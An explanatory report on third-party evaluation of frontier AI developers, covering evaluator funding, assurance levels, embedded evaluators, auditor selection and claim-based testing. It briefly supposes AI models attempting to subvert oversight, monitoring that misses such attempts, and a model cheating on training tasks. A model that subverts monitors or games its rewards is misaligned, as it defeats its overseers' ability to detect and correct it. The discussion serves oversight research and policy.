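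Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fell well short of the letter's conditions. That was a reasonable decision if the pilot leads to better access, but it also shows developers that they can reject some of them and still attract a respected evaluator.

### Testing the developer's claims

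Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is narrower. OpenAI and Apollo agree on a claim, and on the models and period it covers, before Apollo examines the evidence and runs its own tests. This makes it harder for OpenAI to switch to a different claim after a bad result, because it has already stated what it believes to be true.

One claim in the pilot, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion, affects how much the others can be trusted. Suppose a model has attempted subversion five times. Monitoring that catches 90% of attempts would almost certainly have recorded at least one, but monitoring that catches 20% would have a 33% chance (0.8^5) of recording none. Until someone has tested the monitoring, a clean record is therefore weak evidence that the model made no attempts.

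The design reflects Apollo Research's broader case for looking at how a developer trains its models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Apollo Research has separately proposed "training-run assessments", in which an assessor would study versions of the model saved during training, the tasks it practised on, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. For example, a developer that discovered its model cheating on a task might correct the reward that encouraged cheating or simply drop the task. The training records would differ between these two cases even though the final test results could look the same.

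### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. To make this difference clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions warrant. These levels are separate from AL1 to AL3, which describe an evaluator's access to a model.

- AAL-1 is the best that current practice achieves. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
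- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, so it can depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. The paper proposes it as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and begins to address deliberate deception. The paper judged this not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
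- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception serious enough to affect the conclusions. This was also not feasible, and the paper suggests that leading companies try out AAL-3 first.

Neither the new California laws nor the White House accord requires audits to meet a particular level of assurance. A developer can therefore truthfully say it has had an independent audit even if the auditor accepted most of its claims without checking them. Requiring each audit report to state its level of assurance would be an easy improvement.

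Lawmakers could also ask for too much, such as proof that a company had not deceived its auditor. No honest auditor could provide that proof using the methods judged feasible in January 2026, so the developer would have to break the law or find an auditor willing to overstate its confidence.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, apart from free model access and credits, and relies on donations. But it still depends on developers for access. METR staff member Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the state assembly member behind AB 1405, has heard the same from other evaluators and wonders what they avoid saying to be invited back.

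Donations have drawbacks too. A donor worried about AI catastrophe might prefer alarming findings, and one with shares in an AI company might prefer reassuring ones. Donors also don't have to give more if a new law requires every frontier developer to have a yearly audit.

The main argument for evaluators that charge is that fees can grow with demand. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but the nonprofits it was discussing pilots with would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide. The open letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings, so evaluators that charge would still be tempted by repeat business. Their other income matters too. Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and selling it to a developer that Apollo was assessing would create a smaller version of Accenture's problem.

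CDT (2025), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, helps explain the trade-off between independence and access. It ranks assessments by independence. Self-assessment is at the bottom, but a company has direct access to its own systems and can be very thorough. An outsider with little stake in the result is more credible but has to get that access from the company. Embedded evaluators are meant to combine the company's access with an outsider's credibility, so their funding needs more protection than the funding of evaluators who test only public products.

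Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. California's report proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, but the money would go to a public computing project. Evaluators would still depend on developers as much as before, unless the state also assigned evaluators to developers. A pool has a similar weakness if each developer can still choose who receives its share. The Gujarat trial did not test central payment on its own.

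### How a developer might respond

A developer choosing an auditor from a registry would look for the most lenient one. Suppose the registry lists ten auditors. Nine would miss a particular serious flaw 20% of the time, and the tenth would miss it 80% of the time. A developer that knows its model has the flaw, and knows which auditor is lenient, can choose that auditor and pass 80% of the time. If the state picks the auditor at random, the developer's chance of passing falls to 26%. Removing the lenient auditor from the registry would reduce it to 20%, but the state would first have to identify that auditor.

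The registry could therefore make matters worse if listing lenient auditors gave them official credibility. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues recommend creating a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants. They also favour standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't seek out an auditor who accepts worse terms.

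When a law specifies what an audit must contain, a developer can do only what it requires. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and an employer can decide that its tool does neither. A frontier developer could similarly avoid a rule about "dangerous" models by reporting a test score just below the threshold.

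Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen their scope when they find something unexpected. They would also protect the criteria against gaming. This makes it harder for developers to prepare for an audit, but it also makes results less comparable between companies. A fixed core of tests with some time left for open investigation would be a sensible compromise.

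Under a claim-based design, a developer can instead narrow the claims. The claim "Model A did not attempt subversion between January and June" may be true even if Model B attempted it, or if Model A attempted it in July. Apollo's list of the questions it couldn't assess will reveal some of these gaps, but not the ones Apollo had no reason to suspect.

One remedy is to test claims a developer has already made to someone else. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Newsom asked in his order about having outsiders verify them. A company could not easily drop a claim from the assessment if it had already made that claim to the state. However, it might promise less in its next filing, which is a reason for the state to set baseline standards as well.

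### Objections to compulsory and embedded evaluation

CDT supports outside assessment, and its chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, signed the open letter. But CDT warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Assessors can then find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

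Bauer-Kahan takes nearly the opposite view. She fears that voluntary testing will become a performance to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

A law that sets a minimum period of evaluator access could increase access at some developers and reduce it at others. Suppose one developer would voluntarily give an evaluator 60 days and another would give five. If the law requires 20, the second developer must give more, but the first might cut back to 20, which would reduce the total from 65 days to 40. The law could still be worthwhile, because the economic models suggest that the developers most reluctant to be examined often have the most to hide. It could also limit the loss by requiring every developer to publish how much access it gave, so that developers still got credit for exceeding the minimum.

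CDT is also concerned that assessments will neglect the harms that affect people most. California's report concentrates on catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and children's mental health. Its co-authors reply that a system of accredited auditors will make those other harms easier to evaluate later. That may be true of the licensing rules, but CDT's guidelines note that proper assessment draws on expertise in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, and an auditor licensed to test for cyberattacks won't necessarily know how to assess a chatbot's effects on children's mental health.

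A different objection is that access alone proves little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluations produce useful results now that companies have promised evaluators access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to know whether results are informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations were becoming less accurate as AI systems grew more complex.

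An evaluator's presence in the building shouldn't be taken as a sign of safety. As a partial answer, OpenAI has proposed that evaluation reports specify the claim being tested and give evidence that the result is valid. A reader could then see, for example, that a test of a model in a simulated office is weak evidence of how 1,000 copies of it would behave together.

Apollo replies that evaluators can't get some evidence without access. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't learn what it did during training, however well designed the tests are. Evaluators also need enough access to check the developer's evidence that its tests are valid, because the developer may not realise that a test it chose is weak, or may not want to say so.
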